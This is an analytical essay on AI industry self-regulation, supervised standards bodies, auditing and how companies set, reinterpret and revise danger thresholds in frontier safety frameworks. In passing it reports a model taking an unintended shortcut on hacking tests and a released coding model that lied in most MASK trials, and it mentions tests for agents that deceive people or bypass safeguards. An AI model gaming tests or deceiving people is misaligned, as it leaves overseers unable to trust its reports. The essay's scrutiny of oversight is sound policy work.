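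In the model, at least, an honest developer may be worse off with a pledge that carries no penalty than with no pledge, because it slows down for a rival that does not. Trump's defence of the September accord, quoted in the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, amounts to a claim that shame can deter a breach as a fine would. That is possible, and Han and colleagues themselves suggest damage to a cheat's public reputation as a punishment. But it works only if others notice the breach and then leave the cheat worse off for it. The accord's independent audits may reveal a breach, but the accord sets no penalty for one. The binding enforcement or federal oversight that the Atlantic Council calls for would supply the means of punishment that the model assumes. Most safety frameworks fit the model even less well, since a company adopts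 one alone and has no partner with the right to punish it.

### Replies to the structural concerns

Supporters can respond to criticism about the lack of shared thresholds by pointing to the industry's own guidance. The Frontier Model Forum finds that frameworks typically use two kinds of threshold in sequence. The first marks a capability that could enable extreme harm, and the second marks whether the model is safe enough to release or train further once safeguards are in place. The Forum also reports an emerging consensus on which dangers a framework should cover. Its members' frameworks all cover at least two of these three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and dangerous autonomous behaviour by models.

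Critics answer that companies can agree on the topics without agreeing on the levels. The Forum concedes that approaches vary, and it leaves open what a company should measure a new model's risk against. A fixed historical standard is clear, but may handicap a careful company if others proceed with weaker safeguards. Counting only the risk that a model adds to what is already available can lead to "risk creep", in which each release adds little to the one before but the total keeps rising. Companies can also ignore guidance they disagree with.

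Supporters' newer reply on commercial incentives is to replace some rigid promises with public goals. In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic committed to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets against which it will grade its own progress. One target is a method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting them. Another is a central record of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of misconduct by people or models. Supporters argue that a rigid promise gives a company a reason to deny that its model has crossed a threshold, whereas a goal can still push staff to act. Karnofsky adds that safety advocates should seek the most risk reduction for a given amount of "business pain", since burdensome rules with modest benefits invite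 a backlash.

Critics can reply that this removes the pressure by removing the obligation. The company chooses the goals, grades its own work and may decide that a missed target was too ambitious. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest, and a goal that a company sets for itself does not ensure this. Karnofsky accepts that the policy's text does little to guarantee good roadmaps. He relies on employees to take the work seriously and on outsiders to compare results, so his reply works best for the companies that need the least oversight.

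As for the blind spot, Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, explaining how its models' abilities, the harms they might cause and its safeguards relate to one another. In some circumstances, outside experts must review a version with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Critics object that Anthropic picks the reviewers and decides when a review is required. Its models did not yet require one when it announced the policy, though it was already running trial reviews. Karnofsky has said the requirement would ideally apply somewhat earlier. A voluntary report also gives a regulator no right to ask for what it leaves out.

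### Permanent arrangement or bridge to law

Few defenders of voluntary rules want to rely on them alone permanently. The Trump administration comes closest to that position. Duball reported after the accord's signing in September that the United States would stick to a self-regulatory framework, although the accord allows for later legislation.

Juan Londono of the Cato Institute appears to prefer a small amount of uniform law to a permanent voluntary system, although he wrote in October that the accord "charts a path toward a self-regulation standard". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it were a single statute that overrode state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. A month later, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) favoured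 light-touch legislation that addresses core concerns without sacrificing innovation. However, a weak federal statute could leave companies with fewer duties than California, New York and Illinois now impose.

Ball also supports some legislation, including transparency requirements and protection for whistle-blowers, which he thinks would help in almost any future. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that statutes on frontier AI cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law would not have to depend on a computing threshold that goes out of date.

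Karnofsky and Amodei want voluntary frameworks to lead to stricter rules. Karnofsky agrees that society cannot leave AI safety to the companies. If political will grew, he would back a system inspired by the Food and Drug Administration, in which developers must make the case that risks are low but may choose how. Amodei proposes a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally. This puts the testbed argument into practice, with a company trying a rule on itself and then asking lawmakers to apply it to everyone.

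People who want voluntary rules to be permanent have to show that the rules work without enforcement, while those who see them as a step toward legislation have to show that laws follow. The record on legislation is mixed so far, since three states have acted but Congress has not passed a law to replace the 2023 White House pledges. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that federal action on safety had been slow, and that its thresholds had done less than it hoped to create agreement about the risks.

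## The case for self-regulation under public supervision

The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that built it, and that company profits from releasing it. Advocates of supervised self-regulation want to use these employees' knowledge while a public authority stops the company from deciding whether its own model passes.

The heads of the leading AI companies disagree about how much government such an arrangement should involve. Axios reported that Dario Amodei wants a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block model releases from the agency's first day. That would be ordinary public regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body that would operate under federal oversight and begin with voluntary reviews. His proposal is one of four main designs that stop short of a full government regulator.

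### A membership body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, writes rules and fines its members. It also licenses the people who sell securities, watches trading for manipulation and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities with the public to belong to FINRA, so those firms can't quit to avoid its rules, and expulsion can put them out of business.

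In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis proposed an AI equivalent. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of the funding, so that the body could hire top researchers and pay for large-scale computing. The body would write the tests and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to run those related to national security. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, and signs that an AI agent was deceiving people or trying to bypass its safeguards.

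A model would count as a frontier model if it scored above set levels on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. Unlike the computing threshold in California's SB 53, these benchmarks could keep pace as algorithms improve. Models that scored lower, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could release a frontier model in the United States only if it passed them. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not tune their models to pass. It might also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger were serious enough. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready to become compulsory, and until that decision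 was made, a developer could decline to take part.

Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In September, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that they were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

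By the end of that month, the plan no longer had a public supervisor. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea. The three companies decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027.

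The authority's planned tasks are fairly substantial. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, lists support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, and a system for accrediting auditors. The authority would also specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. The founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests some models.

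This is in effect FINRA without the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) overseeing it. Common standards would still be better than separate thresholds at each company, but the founders had not said what the authority could do to a member that ignored the standards. The authority still appeared to be a plan in December 2026.

### Licensed regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more unusual design in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer covered by the law would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulators would write the detailed rules, inspect their clients and compete to find cheaper or better methods. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licence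 of any that fell short.

For example, the government might require that expert attackers almost never get useful help with a chemical weapon from a model. One regulator might require strict filters on what the model says, while another might allow looser filters but require the developer to check the identity of customers who ask about dangerous chemistry. Officials would not need to know in advance which approach works better. This arrangement relies on the supporters' argument from expertise but does not depend on their conclusion that companies should supervise themselves.

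Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes, which is feasible for common harms but difficult for rare disasters. Suppose the government will accept a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe at each company, and a lax regulator allows 1%. If the lax regulator oversees five companies for ten years, the chance that no catastrophe occurs is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. Its record would probably show no catastrophes, even though it allowed ten times the acceptable risk. The government would therefore also have to judge it by near misses and test results, which would require much of the technical skill that the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

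No government has adopted the full design for AI, although California has taken up the idea of licensing private bodies to check AI companies.

### Independent verifiers and a reason to use them

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government has approved to check AI models or companies against a standard. Unlike in a regulatory market, a developer does not have to hire one, but the law can reward it for doing so, most often with some protection in court. If someone sued over harm from a verified model, the court might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the claimant would have to prove otherwise.

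If the reward for verification is too small, developers will not bother with it. But complete immunity would let a developer obtain a certificate and stop worrying about dangers that the verifier had missed. A presumption that claimants can overturn leaves developers some reason to address those dangers.

California has gone furthest in setting up such verifiers. An early draft of its SB 813 offered certified developers protection in some lawsuits. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 sets criteria for designating verifiers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), which mentions no such protection. If the final law offers no protection or other reward, developers will need another reason to hire a verifier. The state must certify the verifiers by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

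A new Illinois law requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, rather than rewarding those that choose to, and Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, would also rely on independent verifiers.

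### Private standards under a public regulator

American financial accounting divides the work among more bodies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private organisation, writes the accounting rules for listed companies. The SEC, which has the legal authority to set those rules itself, recognises the board's standards and can enforce them. Private accounting firms audit the companies. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect and discipline the auditors under the SEC's supervision.

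In an AI version, a private board would write standards for testing and security, a federal regulator would adopt them, and audit firms would check the developers. A separate inspector would re-examine a sample of the audits. The White House accord includes only the parts of this system that operate within or alongside the developers. By December 2026, nobody had set up a public regulator to enforce the standards or an inspector to check the auditors.

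| Design | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who can punish | Who oversees the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership body (Hassabis's version) | The body, at first with developers' help | The body, with federal agencies | Mostly the industry | Once tests are compulsory, a failing model stays off the US market | The federal government |
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes; private regulators write the rules | The private regulators | Developers, as clients | The private regulators, with government behind them | The government, which can withdraw licences |
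| Independent verifiers | A public agency, or verifiers with its approval | The verifiers | Usually developers | Verifiers can refuse a certificate; the developer then loses any legal benefit | The agency that approves verifiers |
| Accounting model | A private board | Private audit firms | Audited companies | The regulator punishes companies; an oversight board disciplines auditors | The regulator |

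The industry pays under every design. The designs differ more in what happens after a company fails, and the actual proposals are also least complete on this point.

### Responsive regulation and the ladder of sanctions

Much of the theory behind supervised self-regulation comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argued that punishing every breach will antagonise companies that wanted to comply, and that relying only on persuasion will let the others exploit the regulator. Since the regulator often cannot tell which kind of company it is dealing with, it should start with persuasion, move to tougher sanctions if the company does not respond, and ease off when it does.

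Suppose an AI company's safety framework, which the regulator has approved, requires outside testing of each new AI agent before staff give it internet access. An inspector finds that engineers have been using an untested agent online for three weeks. The response might go as follows:

1. **Persuasion.** The regulator asks the company to disconnect the agent, test it and explain what happened. If a manager misread the rule, the matter ends there.
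2. **Warning.** The company does the same with its next agent. The regulator issues a formal warning and sets a deadline for fixing the approval process.
3. **Fine.** The company misses the deadline, and the regulator fines it $30 million.
4. **Direct control.** The company connects another untested agent. The regulator now writes the testing rule itself and stations inspectors in the building.
5. **Suspension.** The company obstructs the inspectors, and the regulator bars it from releasing new models for six months.
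6. **Loss of licence.** The company still refuses to comply and loses the right to develop frontier models.

Ayres and Braithwaite expected regulators to settle most cases near the bottom of the pyramid, but only because companies know the regulator can impose the harsher penalties at the top. Suppose the company saves $20 million each time it skips the tests, and the regulator catches half of the breaches. If the $30 million fine were the worst penalty, a breach would cost the company $15 million on average, so it would gain by continuing to skip the tests. If the next breach could bring a suspension that costs it $500 million, the average cost would be $250 million. A company that cares only about money would then comply, and the regulator would probably never have to suspend it.

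The White House accord offers little means of enforcement beyond persuasion and bad publicity. The industry's planned authority might add expulsion, but that threat is weak if a developer can sell its models without being a member. The theory therefore supports a legal backstop even where private bodies handle nearly all the cases.

It also fits some AI risks badly. Escalation gives a company several chances, which is reasonable for late paperwork but not for an agent that could break into another company's systems during those first three weeks. For such dangers, the regulator would need the power to order a halt before negotiating. It would also need to discover breaches while they are small, and the 50% detection rate in the example may be too high for conduct inside a company.

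### Building an auditing profession

All of these designs need competent people whom others trust to examine AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop methods and standards for this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, defines such auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information.

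The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, much as the better outside evaluations do today. Auditors at higher levels see more of the company and take less on trust. Level 4 means continuous verification that could withstand the company's attempts to deceive the auditor and would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the general baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

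These levels would make the word "audited" more informative. Two companies could each honour the White House accord by hiring an auditor, even if one auditor spent a week reading documents and the other spent six months inside the company. The accord does not specify a level, so people could easily mistake a low-level audit for a high-level one.

A profession also needs rules of entry. California's AB 1405, which Newsom signed along with SB 813, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. Auditors also need evidence to inspect. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without independent verifiers and records made at the time. An auditor who arrives after an accident cannot easily reconstruct what managers knew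 when they approved a release.

### Objections and replies

#### Large members could capture the body

The three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be among the first it judged. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who might have little say in its standards. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can anger any one of them without much risk, but an AI body with five or six large members could lose a big part of its budget if one left.

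Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a board with a seat for each member firm and independent directors whom the supervising agency must approve. In response to concerns about capture, he argues that companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, and that a formal process would at least give government and outsiders a defined role. This is a fair point against the status quo, but it does little to support self-regulation without a supervising agency. As a further protection, Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to take violators to court themselves. A compulsory fee set by law would also stop members from using their contributions as leverage.

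#### Cooperation could break antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Developers are unlikely to face legal trouble for agreeing on how to test for biological risks, but agreeing to delay new models, as Hassabis's body might ask them to do in an emergency, is legally much riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

Public supervision is a large part of the reply to the antitrust objection. In 1963 the Supreme Court found that the New York Stock Exchange had violated antitrust law by making its members cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. In 1975 the Court let stock exchanges fix commission rates, largely because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates and the SEC was using it. An AI body with a public supervisor and a clear legal mandate could expect more protection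 than a purely private one, so the companies' decision to proceed without the government probably increased their legal risk. Congress could remove most of that risk with a narrow exemption. Until then, companies can ask the Justice Department how it would view a particular agreement.

#### There are too few qualified auditors

Few people outside the companies can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, but the accord's six signatories all need an auditor by the same date. Some members of the working group behind the planned authority also doubt that the government's own testing office has the resources for increasingly complex tests. The shortage also affects who pays. Stan reported that METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free.

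Industry funding would let a standards body pay market wages, and Mark suggests that companies also lend it their research and safety staff. These staff would bring badly needed skills, but they would probably return to an employer bound by the rules they helped write. A more promising reply is that much of the work does not require rare expertise. California's laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Someone trained in ordinary auditing can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether a manager overrode the result. The scarce specialists could then concentrate on whether the tests were any good.

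#### Audits may check against empty standards

Even a level 4 audit cannot make up for a vague standard, because the level describes only how thoroughly the auditor checked. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's two laws partly because the state would set up its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

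Advocates reply that standards improve with use, and that waiting for good ones leaves each company to follow its own. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter at first, and drop those that models had outgrown. This approach is reasonable if everyone treats the early audits as trials, but dangerous if companies present them as proof of safety or a court gives a developer legal protection because of them.

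Better tests would not be enough either. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center's AI Governance Lab, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She wants agreed ways of measuring risk, channels for reporting failed checks to relevant outsiders, and a duty to fix what the testers find. A private body could develop the measurements, but only a contract or a law can keep a company from dropping the duty when it becomes expensive.

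## Danger thresholds: who sets them, interprets them and moves them

An auditor needs a standard to check a company against, and for frontier models that standard is usually a danger threshold the company chose itself. Such a threshold limits a company only if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it and the company cannot then change or reinterpret it. Most published thresholds are too vague to meet the first condition. The evidence on the second is more mixed, because a revision that looks self-serving may also be a sensible response to a test that no longer works.

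### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored what twelve of the frameworks promise against 65 criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them and setting thresholds, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 50% if it covers the criterion moderately well and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

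Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The Emirati technology company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve considerably by copying what their peers already publish.

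Scores were especially low in the group of criteria that covers thresholds. OpenAI scored highest, at 28%, and a company that copied the best practice on each criterion would reach only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance. A company could, for example, accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that misuse of its model kills a thousand people. Instead, companies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" in their frameworks without explaining how to measure them.

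Stelling and colleagues propose that a company start from its risk tolerance and derive two conditions from it, one for the model and one for the safeguards. Suppose the company decides that if a model can complete half of a set of simulated cyberattacks, its filters must block 99% of requests for that kind of help. It would then have to show why 99% keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance. If it later lowered the requirement to 95%, outsiders could ask whether the risk was still within that tolerance, but only if the company had stated it.

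Companies also choose which dangers get a threshold. Nine of the twelve track between two and four kinds of risk, and most do not explain why they left others out. Cohere said it excluded nuclear and radiological risks, and models that act or copy themselves autonomously, because it considered the research on those dangers immature. No framework commits its company to a process for finding kinds of danger that are not yet on the list.

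The researchers also found commitments that had weakened without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds, and the final framework of August 2025 left them out. xAI broke no rule in force, because the draft was not binding.

The study's main limit is that it scores documents rather than conduct. A company with careful private practices and a short framework could score below a careless company with a more detailed one. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even if a model would become dangerous before reaching it. The ranking depends on the choice of evidence too. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta a point ahead because Meta's framework contained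 more explicit commitments. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

They describe their criteria as aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop such practices. Low scores are therefore unsurprising. The gap between 18% and 54% is more informative, because it shows what AI companies have been able to write down.

Some of the documents have changed since the study, which covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the 2026 rewrite. Meta's original framework based its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases them on how far a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a scenario that could end in catastrophe. Some models probably reach the new thresholds earlier, but Meta still decides what counts as substantial.

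### How Google rewrote its cyberattack threshold

Google's revision of its cyberattack threshold, two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro, is the critics' standard example of a company changing a danger threshold. Anyone can compare the wording because Google publishes each version of its framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) dates from February 2025 and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) from September. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) followed in April 2026 and was still the latest on Google DeepMind's list that July.

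| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cyber threshold | The model helps significantly with high-impact attacks, cutting their overall cost at least tenfold | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Same wording |
| Point of comparison | AI tools of 2024 | No generative AI | No generative AI |
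| Separate threshold for cheap, automated attacks on weakly defended organisations | Yes | No | No |
| Recommended security against theft of the model | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2+, with more protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals |

The September revision loosened some terms but also made the threshold easier to reach, because it compares a new model with no generative AI instead of with the AI tools of 2024. Suppose a major attack costs $1 million without generative AI and $400,000 with the 2024 tools. Under the February wording, a new model crossed the threshold only if it cut the cost to $40,000. Under the September wording, a model that cuts the cost to $200,000 counts as saving the attacker $800,000, and it crosses the threshold if Google expects that saving to lead to severe extra harm.

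Version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework removed the separate threshold for automated attacks, so a model that could cheaply attack thousands of small firms now reaches a threshold only if Google judges the attacks to be high-impact and the added harm severe. Version 2.0 also said that the response to a worrying model might include pausing its release or further development. Version 3.0 omits that sentence, although a model that reaches a misuse threshold still needs internal approval of its safeguards before external release.

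The clearest loss is that the threshold no longer contains a number. Outsiders could at least argue about whether a model made attacks ten times cheaper, but neither later version gives a figure for severe harm.

Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the September update to lessons from applying earlier versions and to evolving best practice. Its later report on Gemini 3 Pro added that the new method focuses more directly on real-world harm than on a model's abilities in isolation. This aim is reasonable, because a threefold fall in the cost of attacking hospitals could do far more damage than a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack that few criminals want to carry out. But estimating that damage takes more judgement than estimating a cost, and Google makes that judgement itself.

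### Gemini 3 Pro and the change of test

Google's system has an early-warning "alert threshold" below each danger threshold, which it calls a "Critical Capability Level". When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and plans a response. At the Critical Capability Level, the system requires a formal argument that the safeguards are adequate.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results from two sets of simulated hacking tasks. The older set contains 12 hard tasks, each testing a single difficult step, such as writing a program that exploits a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google's experts counted them because they thought the model could probably have solved those tasks properly. The score put the model above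 the alert threshold.

Each of the 13 tasks in the newer set simulates a whole attack. A model might have to explore a target, exploit a weakness, map the network behind it and then break into a second machine. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from start to finish. The conditions were fairly generous, since Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each task it reported and counted a single success as a pass. Google concluded from these preliminary results that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level, but kept safeguards as a precaution.

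Google's defenders can say that it replaced a test that had become too easy. When a model solves 11 of 12 tasks, the test has almost no room left to measure improvement in the next model, and Google says it commissioned the harder set from the same outside developer because it expected this to happen. It also published the high score on the old tasks and acknowledged that the model had reached the alert threshold. Even before the change, the old tasks were not enough to establish that a model was at the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, and after further analysis Google judged it to be below the critical one.

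One reason to think the standard was diluted is the timing, since the wording changed in September and the harder test helped clear the model in November. Another is that the new test doesn't match the threshold. The threshold concerns help to attackers, but the published result counts only attacks the model finished by itself. A model that carried out three of four stages and left the last to a human could save a criminal most of the work and still score zero. Google DeepMind itself treats partial automation as making sophisticated attacks cheaper.

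Thirteen tasks are also a small sample. If they fairly represent such attacks, a model that completes one attack in five would fail all 13 about 5% of the time. Failing all 13 therefore makes a success rate well above 20% unlikely, but it does not rule out a lower rate that would still be useful to a criminal with many targets.

The same report has stronger evidence that a threshold moved in its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on reasoning, had reached the alert threshold in this area, and Google at first could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Under the revised framework, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. Yet it improved on a set of biology benchmarks, did markedly better than Deep Think on questions about cloning, and showed no significant change on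 a test of virology troubleshooting. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have stayed below the threshold more because the rules changed than because it was less capable. Google considers the new rules better matched to real-world harm, which may be true, and it kept its safeguards in this area as well.

The published record does not settle whether Google weakened its cyberattack standard or improved it. The following information would help:

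- **The result under the old wording.** Google says its hacking tasks are meant to show how much cheaper a model makes attacks, so it could probably estimate the figure that the February threshold required. If Gemini 3 Pro cut costs by half, the revision made no difference to the verdict. If it cut them tenfold, the revision may have decided the matter.
- **A pass mark for the new test.** A statement from before the testing that, say, four completed attacks would indicate the critical level would show that Google had not interpreted the result after seeing it.
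- **Results for each stage of the 13 attacks.** These would show how much help the model gave short of completing an attack, and the same results for Gemini 2.5 would show how quickly that help was growing.
- **What the authors of the revision knew.** Dated drafts could show whether they had already seen test results from an early version of Gemini 3 Pro.

Version 3.0 provides none of this and lists only the dates of past versions. Version 3.1 improves on this with a short log of changes, but the log leaves out some important ones. One omitted change is that when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind may now update that threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. In practice, this would presumably mean raising the threshold. Version 3.1 was also the only version that Google issued without a press release, according to *Google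 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### Disputes over what a rule means

A company can also keep a rule's wording unchanged but decide that the rule does not apply to a particular model. Gallagher describes three disputes over such decisions in a piece for the Midas Project, which has criticised all three companies.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics say that under the company's Preparedness Framework, this rating also required safeguards against misalignment. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

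OpenAI argued in its defence that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear and that the safeguards applied.

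OpenAI deserves some credit for giving the model the higher rating and for disclosing the problem, though deep in the report. But under its interpretation, the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to test for. A model could therefore have that ability without triggering them. The framework is a weak constraint on either reading, because either OpenAI released a model in breach of it or the rule has a condition that may never be met.

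xAI's rule was much more precise. Its framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company's defence was that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding.

This defence has some merit, since a benchmark built around conversation may be a poor guide to how a model writes software. But coding models often work as agents, which run programs and change files with little supervision, and an agent that misreports what it has done could be more dangerous than a dishonest chatbot. If xAI thought the benchmark unsuitable for coding models, it could have said so in the framework and set a different test for them. When a company announces an exemption after a model has failed,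 outsiders have no reason to think that the next failure will count. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit.

In Google's case, the question was whether an update was large enough to need new tests. On 12 February 2026, the company released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, then in force, called for a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

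A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety tests and that these supported the decision to release the update. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher thinks this suggests that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used the new model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

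The framework gives Google a partial defence, because it did not require Google DeepMind to repeat the steps of a risk assessment if an earlier one was "still appropriate". A model that gets much better at solving puzzles does not necessarily get better at hacking, and some of the improvement probably came from the extra reasoning time that Deep Think uses. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold, but so had Gemini 3 Pro, so the older evaluation had already produced the same result for cyber risk. Still, a rise from 31% to 85% is hard to call immaterial, and Google could have ended the argument by publishing the additional evaluations when it released the update.

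Two months later, Google changed the rule. Under version 3.1, it must reassess an updated model whose abilities have improved substantially only if it also believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Google had cited that possibility only to explain why reassessment was needed. Version 3.1 does add a procedure for checking for this, which can include shorter versions of the danger tests. But if version 3.1 had been in force in February, Google would have had a much stronger defence. In the change log, Google mentions only "more detail on our risk management process".

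Of the three rules, xAI's was the easiest for the public to check, because anyone could compare 71.9% with 50%. xAI still released the model, but the exact number made the exemption obvious. OpenAI and Google had less exact rules and could offer more plausible defences. A good threshold therefore needs a clear number and a clear statement of which models it covers. It also needs someone other than the company to settle doubtful cases, and no independent body had that role before any of these releases.

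### Whether a changing threshold can still constrain a company

Supporters reply that thresholds have to change as knowledge grows, and the Gemini results show that this is at least partly right. A company that kept using the 12 older tasks would soon learn nothing from them. But a company can replace an easy test without changing the level of danger at which it promised to act. Google changed both within about two months, so outsiders can't easily separate the effects of the two changes. The revision would have been easier to trust if Google had judged one model under both sets of rules.

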